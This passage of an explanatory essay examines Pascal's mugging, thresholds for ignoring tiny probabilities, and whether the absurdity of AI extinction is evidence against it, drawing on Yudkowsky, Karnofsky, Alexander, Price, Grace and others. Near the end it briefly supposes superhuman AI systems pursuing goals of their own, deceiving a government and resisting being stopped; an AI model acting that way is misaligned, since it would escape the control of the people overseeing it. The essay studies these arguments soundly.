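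A commenter on *People neglect small probability events*, a LessWrong post from 2011, defended this approach by analogy with money. Two million dollars is not twice as useful to a person as one million, and the commenter argued that two lives likewise need not be worth twice as much as one. Another commenter replied that saving one person barely changes the size of the world's population, so the second life saved must be worth nearly as much as the first unless the value of an additional life changes sharply at exactly that population size.

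That reply allows a ceiling far above 8 billion lives, but any ceiling causes problems. Someone whose prospects are already close to the ceiling will see little difference between saving a trillion people and saving a trillion trillion, and will turn down the larger number to avoid a slight extra risk. A particular ceiling is also hard to justify without first deciding which muggers to refuse.

### Doubting that one person could matter so much

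Robin Hanson proposed changing the probabilities instead. If a world contains N people, very few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others. A person picked at random therefore has a chance of only about 1/N of being in that position. The expected number of lives at stake is

(1/N) × N = 1,

so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty, and in 2013 he thought it the best idea anyone had offered.

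Yudkowsky's main worry was that it could make a person ignore overwhelming evidence. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the sky tears open to show him at a control panel. Someone who initially gave him one chance in a googolplex of being honest would still have to disbelieve him. She would change her mind only if she saw something a googolplex times more likely if he is honest than if he is not, and no human experience is that informative. A malfunction in her brain would always be more likely. Yudkowsky called such a person a Pascal's Muggle, after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books. She would also reject a simple equation that fitted every observation of dark energy if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex descendants.

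Yudkowsky then noticed that the penalty might not lead to such stubbornness. If the torn sky is a billion times likelier when the mugger is honest, the probability that he is honest rises from 1/N to 10⁹/N. Multiplied by N lives, this gives a billion expected lives, so she should pay. Her decision would depend on the strength of the evidence, not on the number he named. But she would be paying while still practically certain that he was lying, which Yudkowsky found suspicious. Yudkowsky said he would instead conclude that his original probability had been wrong, though he admitted that this was not coherent by the usual rules of probability.

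The leverage penalty also has to be combined with a complexity penalty. Otherwise each possible story contributes about one expected life, and there are infinitely many stories. Yudkowsky called the result his best current idea and said the problem was still wide open. A later Effective Altruism Forum post, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, defended extreme confidence that muggers are lying or mistaken, but conceded that some long shots would remain attractive.

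The penalty matters less for existential risk than one might expect. Yudkowsky supposed that the galaxies within reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived will decide whether that happens. The prior probability of being one of those people is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, the information in 226 coin tosses, and a glance around a room provides far more. This assumes that what people see is not an illusion or a simulation. If most experiences like ours occur in simulations, a person's likely influence on the real future is much smaller.

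### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest policy is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Bernoulli suggested something similar after posing a famous problem in 1713. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if it happens on the second, four on the third, and so on. The expected prize is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …,

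which is infinite, though few people would pay much to play. Bernoulli considered more than five tosses "morally impossible", and so not worth counting.

People do seem to behave roughly like this. *People neglect small probability events* quotes Hanson's account of an experiment that asked students what they would pay for shortened versions of the game. They would pay about the same for every version that included chances smaller than 1/16 and top prizes above 16 euros. Hanson suspected that people limit how many possibilities they consider at once, and thought this was a bad sign for efforts against existential risk. Using 1/16 as a cut-off for policy would be disastrous, since it would mean ignoring a 6% chance of extinction.

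A defensible cut-off would have to be far lower. Gregory Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2023) that chances of one in ten or one in a hundred are far too large to dismiss, but that it is reasonable to dismiss a chance of 10⁻¹⁰. He suggests one in a million as a very conservative boundary. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) seeks a principled cut-off based on an assumption behind expected utility theory that very rare events violate, but acknowledges that the cut-off is still a little arbitrary.

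The result of applying a cut-off also depends on how people describe a danger. Suppose a power station could fail in a thousand different ways, each with a probability of one in ten million. An engineer who ignores every chance below one in a million will ignore all of them, although the total chance of failure is about one in 10,000. She would have to take the danger seriously if she listed them as a single item called "reactor failure".

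### Correcting rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepted expected value reasoning but objected to the numbers people put into it. Many people had told him that charities working on extinction must be the best to support, because any imaginable probability of success would be enough. He replied in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that rough estimates need correcting towards what experience would lead one to expect.

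He took an example from the website BeerAdvocate, which at the time added ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore got

(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97.

By the same rule, a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would get 4.70. It ranks higher despite its lower average because that average is more reliable.

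Charities do not come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used normal distributions, the familiar bell curves, to represent both prior experience and the error in an estimate. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. If experience suggests a value of m with standard deviation s, and a new estimate gives x with an error of standard deviation e, the best combined estimate is

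(m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²).

This is an average of m and x that gives more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose m is 0 and s is 1, and someone estimates that a project is worth 10. If the error in the estimate is 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the error is 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1.

Karnofsky assumed that the error in the mugger's claim is as large as the claim itself, so e equals x and the formula becomes x ÷ (x² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01. The mugger's promise is worth less as it gets larger, which matches most people's intuition about him.

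This result depends on assuming a normal distribution. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply on LessWrong, pointed out that in such a distribution a value ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10²² times less likely than the mean itself. Karnofsky's example therefore almost rules out extraordinary projects before anyone looks at the evidence. If the distribution made extreme values more likely, large estimates would still shrink, but perhaps not enough to change which charity is best. Adjusting an estimate also risks correcting twice if the person who made it has already allowed for the rarity of excellent projects.

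The reply's best evidence is the search for dangerous asteroids, which looks extraordinary on paper but involves no exotic claims. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth about once every hundred million years, a probability of one in a million per century. Astronomers spent roughly $100 million to establish that no such impact was imminent. If each of these impacts would cause extinction, the search cost about $10,000 for each present life saved in expectation, and each $10,000 also saved one ten-billionth of humanity's future. International aid could save a life for about $1,000, by the essay's estimate. The asteroid search was still the better purchase for anyone who values humanity's whole future at more than about ten times the lives of everyone now alive.

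Karnofsky's practical demand was less sweeping than his formula. *People neglect small probability events* quotes a GiveWell interview with Yudkowsky's institute, in which the interviewer accepted many of the institute's controversial premises. He refused to support it based on "an infinitesimal probability of success", which he called a Pascal's mugging, and asked for a credible team and a workable approach. His objection would not apply to a charity that could provide both.

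### The philosophers' version

Each of these answers gives up something attractive, and two philosophers have shown that this is unavoidable. Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God visits a dying person and gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with a probability of only 99.9%. This looks like an excellent trade. He next offers a hundred years, with the probability again multiplied by 0.999, and keeps going. After 50,000 swaps, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years, and the chance that it works is

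0.999^50,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻²².

She will almost certainly die that night unless she refuses a swap at some point or denies that 50,000 improvements in a row add up to an improvement.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unwelcome properties. A reckless theory, such as one that multiplies value by probability with no upper limit on value, recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough. A timid theory, such as bounded utility, permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C, so someone who follows it can end up trading in a circle.

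Nobody lives by an extreme form of timidity, though timidity may sound like common sense. In *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, Francis gives the example of someone who runs out of toilet paper because she won't risk being hit by a car on the way to the shops.

Some philosophers think recklessness is the least bad of the three, and call it fanaticism. In a 2022 article, Hayden Wilkinson defended it with an argument about ancient India. Suppose someone prefers a modest certain benefit to a tiny chance of a vast one. The total value of the world also includes things she cannot affect, such as how well people lived in the Indus Valley thousands of years ago. If she is sufficiently uncertain about those lives, the gamble can give her a better chance of reaching any given total, so she ought to prefer it. Yet if historians told her how well those people had lived, she would go back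 to preferring the certain benefit, whatever the answer was. It seems absurd for her choice to depend on research that she knows would lead her to the same preference in every case. Wilkinson concluded that fanaticism is easier to accept than this.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, was not persuaded by this argument or by a related one from Beckstead and Thomas. He found that the general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism, although restricted versions of those principles support it. All the consistent positions that remained were very strange. Eric Schwitzgebel draws a more relaxed conclusion in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024): if a formal theory leads to paradox when values are huge, people can put it aside, as they have done for most of history.

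Schwitzgebel's advice is sensible in the mugger's case, but following it requires some idea of where expected value reasoning fails. Nothing in the paradox suggests that it fails for a 10% or 1% chance of losing 8 billion people. Whether it fails when the calculation includes 10⁵² future people is much less clear.

### Bostrom's 10⁵⁴ life-years

Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk gives several estimates of how much life the future could hold. The figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that people stay on Earth. If they settle the reachable universe, he calculated, there could be at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. If they also learn to run human minds on computers, the figure rises to 10⁵⁴ life-years, or 10⁵² lives of a century each. He gave this last estimate a 1% chance of being correct and asked what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one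 percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The answer is

10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom writes "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10²⁰ lives and understates his own result by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't change his conclusion, which shows how little the conclusion depends on getting the numbers right.

Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who broadly supported effective altruism, attacked this argument in August 2015. *Stop Adding Zeroes*, a reply by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, quotes him at length. Matthews wrote that the probabilities were "literally just made up". A $1,000 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷ and save 10³⁵ expected lives, or it might cut the risk by about 10⁻⁶⁶ and save a minute fraction of one. He did not believe anyone understood the risk well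 enough to know which figure was right.

Alexander replied that "nothing is ever 10^-66 and you should never use that number". To show how small that probability is, he described a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air. A meteorite hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, and a newspaper settles on his face, reporting that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that the researcher has won the lottery for the second week running. Alexander roughly estimated the probability of all this at 10⁻⁶⁵, so anyone who thinks a donation has a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of helping is treating this story as ten times more likely.

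Taken literally, Alexander's rule is wrong, because any particular sequence of 220 coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁶. But he was right that Matthews had not thought about what the number meant. Alexander also noted that the chance of a giant asteroid strike is well known and vastly larger than 10⁻⁶⁶, so Matthews could not dismiss every existential risk in this way. In his view, a founding belief of effective altruism was that people should at least consider trusting the mathematics when it gives a weird answer. He gave less than a third of his own donations to existential risk, and admitted he could not justify the limit.

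A weaker form of Matthews's objection still holds. With 10⁵² lives at stake, a donation that reduces the risk by only 10⁻⁵² saves one expected life, but no evidence could distinguish that reduction from zero or from an equally small increase. A donation might increase the risk by paying for research that makes dangerous systems easier to build, and that increase would also be multiplied by 10⁵² lives.

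### Whether concern about AI depends on tiny probabilities

Alexander agreed with Matthews that the argument was philosophically shaky, and said that people worried about AI did not depend on it or use it very often. Yudkowsky was more emphatic, writing in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013) that he rejected "all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk. He thought that people who plan their lives around a one-in-10,000 chance of a huge payoff nearly always fail.

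Yudkowsky illustrated this with the rest of the story about Enrico Fermi, who had said "Nuts!" to the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said it was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Rabi's reply supports weighing probabilities by their stakes, but Yudkowsky thought the real mistake was the 10% estimate, because nothing then known in physics made a chain reaction unlikely. He suspected that if Fermi had foreseen the reply, he would have said one in 10,000 and ended the conversation. People who refuse to act on small probabilities therefore have to be equally strict about how they estimate them.

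Yudkowsky wanted his colleagues to argue in the same way. In a comment on *People neglect small probability events*, he said he kept telling them never to answer "AI risks are small" with "but a small probability is still worth addressing", because that sounds like an attempt to avoid discussing the probability and like something people say when their case is weak. He thought the risk was above 5% and that they should defend that figure directly. According to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, people who work on AI safety give estimates such as 10%, 20% or 50% when asked, and never one in a sextillion.

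If these estimates are all too high, a person who believes them is mistaken about the facts of AI, but she is not reasoning like the mugger's victim. She thinks the catastrophe could well happen, and would have reason to worry about it even if humanity had no future beyond the people now alive.

The problem can still arise when vast future populations are at stake. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and a tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it, rather than claiming magic powers. If 10⁵² lives are at stake and the pint has a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving them, buying it saves a trillion lives in expectation.

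Yudkowsky answers such cases by saying that something else should have a much better chance of affecting the same future, so there is no need to chase tiny probabilities. This is a good reason to work on AI or pandemics instead of buying pints, but it does not settle how much existential risk should count against everything else. If even a very small reduction in existential risk would be worth more than a malaria net, as Yudkowsky accepts in his essay, his answer does not explain why anyone should ever pay for one, or buy a friend a pint for its own sake.

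### One person's share of the effort

People often confuse the probability of a catastrophe with the probability that one person's work will prevent it. The first may be large while the second is tiny. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and that one researcher's career reduces this risk by one part in a million, from 10% to 9.99999%. The expected number of lives saved is

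0.1 × 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800.

This estimate excludes future people. Few careers save as many as the 800 lives the researcher saves in expectation, even with only a one-in-ten-million chance of making the difference.

That chance is below Lewis's boundary of one in a million, so someone who applied the boundary to individuals would tell her not to bother. But if a million people could each remove an equal share of the risk, together they would remove all of it, and nobody would call a 10% chance of saving everyone a Pascal's mugging. Like the engineer with her list of faults, they would be dismissing small parts of a risk they would take seriously as a whole. Yudkowsky also judged the project as a whole. Each additional dollar given to a large project that either succeeds or fails has a very small chance of mattering, but he thought the comparison with Pascal appropriate only if the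 entire project had a tiny chance of success.

The researcher still has to justify both of her numbers. Forecasters disagree widely about the 10%. The one part in a million is harder to check, because nobody can observe how much a career has changed the chance of something that has not happened, or even be sure that the career reduced the risk. Her work also has to be worth its cost. At $1,000 a life, $800,000 of international aid would save 800 people, with far more certainty.

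## Whether sounding absurd is evidence against a prediction

Many people consider extinction from AI very unlikely because the idea sounds absurd, without having examined any argument about it. Early in 2023 a reporter asked the White House press secretary whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth, and she could not help laughing. The AI researcher David Krueger recounts this in *Facing AI extinction* (2023), and admits that before 2012 he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime. Whether it is reasonable to dismiss a prediction because it sounds absurd depends on how often such predictions come true.

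### Yudkowsky's case against the heuristic

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky described the absurdity heuristic as the opposite of representativeness, which is the habit of judging something probable because it looks typical. The students betting on die rolls apparently did this. His examples of absurd events were an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and machines thinking.

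Yudkowsky suspected that people react more strongly to an absurd claim when it invalidates a plan or suggests cheating. A stranger who says he saw a little blue man in the street merely seems odd, but if he says the man will bring a pot of gold in exchange for the listener's wallet, he sounds like a swindler. Yudkowsky thought predictions about future technology provoked an unusually violent reaction of this kind.

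Dismissing predictions that sound absurd usually works, but it has exceptions. Most objects fall when released, for example, but helium balloons rise. Yudkowsky thought people could predict many such exceptions. Someone who knows the relevant physics can calculate how fast a balloon will rise, and should trust the calculation over their sense of what objects normally do. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for selling shares in a radio telephone company. His accusers called it "absurd and deliberately misleading" to say that people would soon transmit the human voice across the Atlantic.

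Abstract evidence, such as statistics, should also override a sense of absurdity. Yudkowsky's example was research that he took to show no net benefit from additional medical spending, which people reject because they take it for granted that medicine cures. Finally, the heuristic fails when the world changes too much between the prediction and the outcome, and he thought fifty years was usually long enough for this.

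Yudkowsky did not conclude that anything can happen. He wrote that no event of the twentieth century had violated the conservation of energy, which physicists knew in 1850. A commenter pointed out that nuclear reactions violate the 1850 version of the law. The law survived because physicists began to count mass as a form of energy.

He wrote that over the last few centuries the heuristic had done worse than "maximum entropy", or spreading probability evenly over the possibilities, and that people "would have been better off saying 'I don't know'."

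### Scoring the word "absurd"

One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had judged the heuristic by a selected sample. Many things that happened in the twentieth century would have looked absurd in 1900, but so would countless things that never happened, and a fair test would include both. The commenter also remembered reading a list of predictions from 1900, of which perhaps half had been close to right. The list is weak evidence about absurd predictions, because its compiler presumably chose predictions that seemed sensible.

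A logarithmic scoring rule shows what Yudkowsky's claim would require. It gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability she assigned to what actually happened, so a perfect score is 0 and a confident mistake costs a great deal. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to everything she calls absurd, and a fraction f of those things come true. Her average score is

f × ln(0.01) + (1 − f) × ln(0.99) = −0.010 − 4.595 × f.

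Someone who says 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores ln(0.5) = −0.693. The two scores are equal when

f = (0.693 − 0.010) ÷ 4.595 ≈ 0.149.

The forecaster therefore does worse than admitting ignorance only if more than about 15% of the predictions she calls absurd come true. If she gives them a probability of 0.1% instead, each mistake counts against her more, and the threshold falls to about 10%. At a probability of one in a million, it is about 5%.

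None of the commenters produced a count, but 15% seems far too high for every strange prediction anyone could have made in 1900. Many of those predictions also contradicted one another. Giving 50% to each of three incompatible predictions adds up to 150%, so "I don't know" cannot mean 50% every time.

Another commenter defended a weaker version of Yudkowsky's point. Suppose that one in ten absurd predictions comes true. The table compares three ways of forecasting ten such predictions, of which one comes true.

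| Chance given to each prediction | Probability given to the actual results |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.99⁹ × 0.01 ≈ 0.009 |
| 10% | 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039 |

Suppose that one of ten independent, absurd-sounding predictions comes true. A forecaster who dismissed each as absurd, giving it a 1% chance, would have assigned the actual set of outcomes about nine times the probability assigned by someone who claimed total ignorance and gave each 50%. But someone who gave each 10% would have done about four times better than the forecaster who said 1%, because the penalty for being confidently wrong about one prediction outweighs the small gains from being more confident about the other nine.

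The commenter who had complained about the selected sample later decided that people were using "absurd" in two ways. One meaning is that a claim is implausible on its surface, which is some evidence against it. The other is that the claim has almost no chance of being true, and surface implausibility alone never justifies that conclusion about the distant future. This seems right. A strange prediction deserves a lower probability than a familiar one, but its strangeness cannot justify a probability as low as one in a million.

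### Where an argument has to stop

Scott Alexander, who takes AI risk seriously, defended the heuristic after he mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for what he described as a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. A reader asked whether this was the same bias that leads people to laugh at AI risk. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander replied that every argument eventually rests on a judgement of absurdity. If he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everyone else, and even if he checked their past projects, he would be assuming that they had no secret construction technology.

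Alexander thought that a writer in public debate can stop once the audience agrees that the alternative is absurd. That isn't enough when informed people disagree. As a young man, he looked for rebuttals to a book on extrasensory perception and found mostly mockery, which gave him no reason to reject the book. By this standard, someone who wants to persuade others that AI is safe has to offer an argument.

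Alexander had only what he called a mediocre answer for people thinking alone. They can occasionally check a belief they feel sure of, and they can record their predictions. If a third of the things they give a 1% chance come true, they are dismissing things too early. They can also ask why a claim has come to their attention. Nobody has a reason to expect a random number between one and a million to be 282,058. But the Saudi government was promising to spend $500 billion on Neom, so to dismiss Neom, Alexander had to explain why the government would do that. He blamed a megalomaniac king and frightened advisers, and admitted that he normally dislikes such explanations. Someone who dismisses AI risk likewise has to explain why leading AI scientists signed a statement about extinction.

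### Rules of thumb that the AI case fails

People without time to study every alarming claim need a way to filter them. Krueger's *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* collects eight sensible rules that would lead a busy machine-learning researcher to ignore existential risk from AI ("x-risk"). Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who already knew the arguments, still found six of the eight rules compelling.

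| Rule of thumb | Why the case for AI risk seems to fail it | Compelling to Shah? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust experts over outsiders | The worriers are people like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking | No |
| Discount alarm about new technology | Past prophets of doom were wrong | Yes |
| Ask how it would happen | The best-known scenario is a machine that makes paperclips | Yes |
| Distrust plots from science fiction | Hollywood thought of it first | No |
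| Distrust claims that nobody can test | Nothing could disprove the belief that AI will kill everyone | Yes |
| Distrust extreme predictions | Reality is usually more mundane | Yes |
| Rely on your own experience | The researcher's own systems are "dumb as doorknobs" | Yes |
| Leave distant problems until later | Nobody can yet foresee the specific dangers | Yes |

Krueger wrote the entries from the viewpoint of someone who had barely encountered the subject, and believed that several rested on misunderstandings. A senior safety researcher complained that he had made the sceptics' reasons sound foolish. Another commenter distinguished two ideas in the rule about testing. The first is that researchers do better work when experiments quickly correct their mistakes, and the lack of such feedback had kept this commenter out of AI safety for years. The second, that people should trust only claims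 someone has already tested, is useless for warnings because people have to act on a warning before they know whether it was correct.

Shah had heard the arguments and the rules still made him distinctly more sceptical, which is good evidence that they are more than excuses for not listening. Several of the rules have weakened since then. The rule about experts clearly no longer counts against AI risk, given the scientists who signed the 2023 statement. Researchers who rely on their own experience now work with far more capable systems. The poor record of earlier alarms is still as good a reason for doubt as it was.

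A LessWrong post, *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument*, tries to explain why an idea's origin in fiction might count against it. People hear about some ideas because they are sound and about others because they make good stories. If someone knows that an idea makes a good story, she has less reason to think she heard about it because it was sound. The post also defends a simpler intuition, that humanity has grown richer for about 12,000 years and will probably keep doing so.

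Commenters pointed out that a civilisation can never look back on its own extinction, so an unbroken record of survival is less reassuring than it seems. They also noted that the curve the post fits to economic growth gives no meaningful prediction after 2047, so it can't show that growth will continue. Other readers accepted such rules for deciding what deserves attention, but thought that anyone who had studied the detailed arguments should mostly rely on those arguments instead.

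### When a convincing argument is not evidence

That advice works only for people who can tell good arguments from bad ones. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory that seemed obviously correct to him. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, as did the replies to them. He got out of this cycle only by reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive and contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

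This follows from Bayes' theorem. Hearing a convincing argument changes the odds that its conclusion is true as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of being convinced if it is true ÷ chance of being convinced if it is false).

If a listener would find false arguments as convincing as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and being convinced by an argument should not change her mind. If a specialist would be convinced by 90% of true arguments and 30% of false ones, the ratio is 3, and an argument that convinces her should raise a belief she held at 5% to about 14%.

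Alexander thought most people were right to refuse to be argued into anything that sounds weird, because swindlers and extremists can be very persuasive. He also thought society needed some people without this defence, because only they would discover when a basic assumption was wrong. A law student who commented on the essay had studied the history of eugenics and found very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The commenter thought Butler was wrong about nearly everything else and wondered whether he had just been lucky.

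Deferring to experts no longer leads to the same conclusion about AI as it once did. In 2007, someone who ignored clever arguments and deferred to leading computer scientists would have heard little about extinction. Since 2023, some of the most prominent have warned of it, although others disagree.

The economist Tyler Cowen made a related argument about AI, which *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* quotes. He thought that the more people argue about the distant future, the more pessimistic they become, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how it would hold together. He called extinction a "distant possibility, just like every other future". Alexander accepted that the future was uncertain but denied that this made it safe. If a hundred-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth, he argued, someone could list a hundred things the aliens might do,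 only one of which was to kill everyone. That would not make the chance of extinction 1%, because the items need not be equally likely.

Past cases don't settle the matter either, because the estimate depends on which cases are counted. Alexander could count about a hundred major inventions that didn't kill humanity, which suggests that the risk from a new one is close to zero, or about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk close to 100%. Cowen is right that people can talk themselves into predicting disaster, but they can just as easily choose a comparison that reassures them.

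### What people lost with the heuristic

Teaching people to override their sense of the absurd can do harm even when the danger is real. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), Anna Salamon of CFAR drew on twelve years of conversations with "small hundreds" of people who were coming to believe that AI might transform or end the world. She guessed that this change in belief was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion.

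Some of them were no longer sure they were allowed to rest, or agonised over whether to buy a hot cocoa when the money could go to something important. Some could not enjoy a day at the beach with friends, or stopped learning mathematics for fun. Others wondered whether honesty still mattered with so much at stake, or wanted to let a stranger at an AI safety organisation choose their career.

Salamon partly blamed her own community. People arrive with habits that protect them from nonsense and rash decisions, which she called an epistemic immune system. Yudkowsky's essays and CFAR's workshops had weakened some of these habits, including the tendency to reject things because they seem absurd. This could help people notice a real danger, but it also made them worse at recognising some kinds of false claim. An older LessWrong post, *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, gave a similar warning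 and advised people to treat repulsion at their own conclusions as a sign that they might have lost some of this protection.

Readers who recognised themselves in Salamon's description disagreed about the cause. Kaj Sotala had experienced most of these problems, but traced them to older feelings of guilt and worthlessness, and suspected that the community attracted people who already had such feelings. Ben Pace had celebrated his twentieth birthday by giving ten friends a half-hour slide presentation on his life plan. He considered his difficulties a temporary part of a change that had greatly improved his life. Rose Hadshar felt that others had argued her into a job she disliked, and recovered her sense of what she wanted by reading D. H. Lawrence's *Women in Love*.

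These are personal recollections, and Salamon had no comparison group of people who had devoted themselves to another demanding cause. The recollections are not evidence of how likely extinction is, but they suggest that a person can take a strange argument seriously without immediately reorganising her life around it, and that this is wise.

### Standards for belief and standards for attention

Academic critics object that writing about AI risk is too speculative to guide policy. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) analysed 81 papers on existential risk from AI, found by searching two databases of peer-reviewed research in September 2024. Many of the papers compared machines with people in misleading ways, and moved from discussing existing AI to discussing artificial general intelligence without clearly defining the latter. Some assumed that machines would become conscious.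 Almost none discussed the chips, money and political conditions that advanced AI would need.

Bareis and colleagues especially criticized numerical predictions, which they thought made speculation seem objective. They concluded that policymakers should not give these dangers priority over present harms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further by calling the extinction narrative ideology rather than science. It contrasts speculative problems with observable ones, such as job losses and bias.

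The review is a good reason to distrust many of the papers, but a badly argued paper can still have a true conclusion. It also covers only part of the debate, since much of the writing on AI risk has never been peer reviewed, and the review acknowledges that critics seem to publish elsewhere. Restricting policy to observed harms has a drawback here, because nobody will be able to observe an extinction and then respond to it.

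The investor Marc Andreessen, a sceptic whose reasoning *Why They Disagree* reconstructs, holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof and that claims about human extinction from AI are untestable. He also sees a contradiction in imagining a machine clever enough to destroy the world but foolish enough to follow an instruction blindly. The usual scenario avoids this contradiction, because the machine could understand what its makers wanted and still pursue something else.

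The philosopher Huw Price proposed what looks like the opposite standard in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argued that the more damage a failure could do, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail, and their managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk nearer one in 100.

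Price criticised a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of extinction from AI as "fearmongering". He thought that anyone dismissing such a danger carries the heavier burden of proof, because 8 billion people could die if they are wrong. He suggested commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk.

Price and Andreessen are partly answering different questions. We may need very good evidence to believe a strange claim, but even a small chance that it is true may justify investigating it. For example, hospitals test many patients for heart attacks without believing that most of them are having one.

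But Price's principle needs a lower limit. An air crash that kills 150 people has the same expected deaths as a danger to 8 billion people that is about 50 million times less likely. That would put the threshold at around 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, a probability that nobody can estimate, and would leave people vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. Even one in 10 million is below the one-in-a-million boundary that Gregory Lewis proposed for ignoring small probabilities. In practice, Price relies on expert warnings to pick out the dangers that deserve study, much as Alexander asks why a claim has come up.

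### AI results that would have sounded absurd in 2007

In 2007 Yudkowsky gave machines thinking as one example of an absurd event, but recent results have made it a poor example. In January 2025 "Humanity's Last Exam," which introduced a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, reported that the best score by any AI model was 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on the exam using software tools.

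Mathematics provides more striking examples. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and confirmed it the next day.

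Someone who dismissed AI risk in 2007 because computers would never reason at this level can no longer give that reason. She should also trust her sense of the absurd less when it concerns AI, since she was wrong to rely on it for a closely related question. If she gave each of these achievements a 1% chance, she was badly overconfident, unless she also gave 1% to a great many other things that didn't happen. These achievements are also a selected sample, and a fair count would include failed predictions about AI.

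Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is a "canary" for dangerously advanced AI. The proof is good evidence of ability, at least in a field where a computer can check the answer. Bareis and colleagues warn against inferring general intelligence from success at well-defined challenges, and a mathematical proof is among the clearest examples of such a challenge. Running a laboratory or deceiving a government requires other skills, and there is no program to check each step.

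The argument that AI will cause extinction also depends on more than what AI is able to do. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace sets out its usual premises. The first is that superhuman systems would probably be goal-directed, meaning that they would act as if pursuing aims of their own. Supporters expect this because such systems would be commercially useful and training might produce them by accident. Other premises concern what goals those systems would have and whether people could stop them. Alpöge's proof provides little evidence about any of this. Someone who still puts the chance of extinction at 1% may have good reasons, but those reasons now have to concern the goals and control of AI systems, not the absurdity of a machine that thinks.

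## The forecasting tournament on extinction and what its numbers mean

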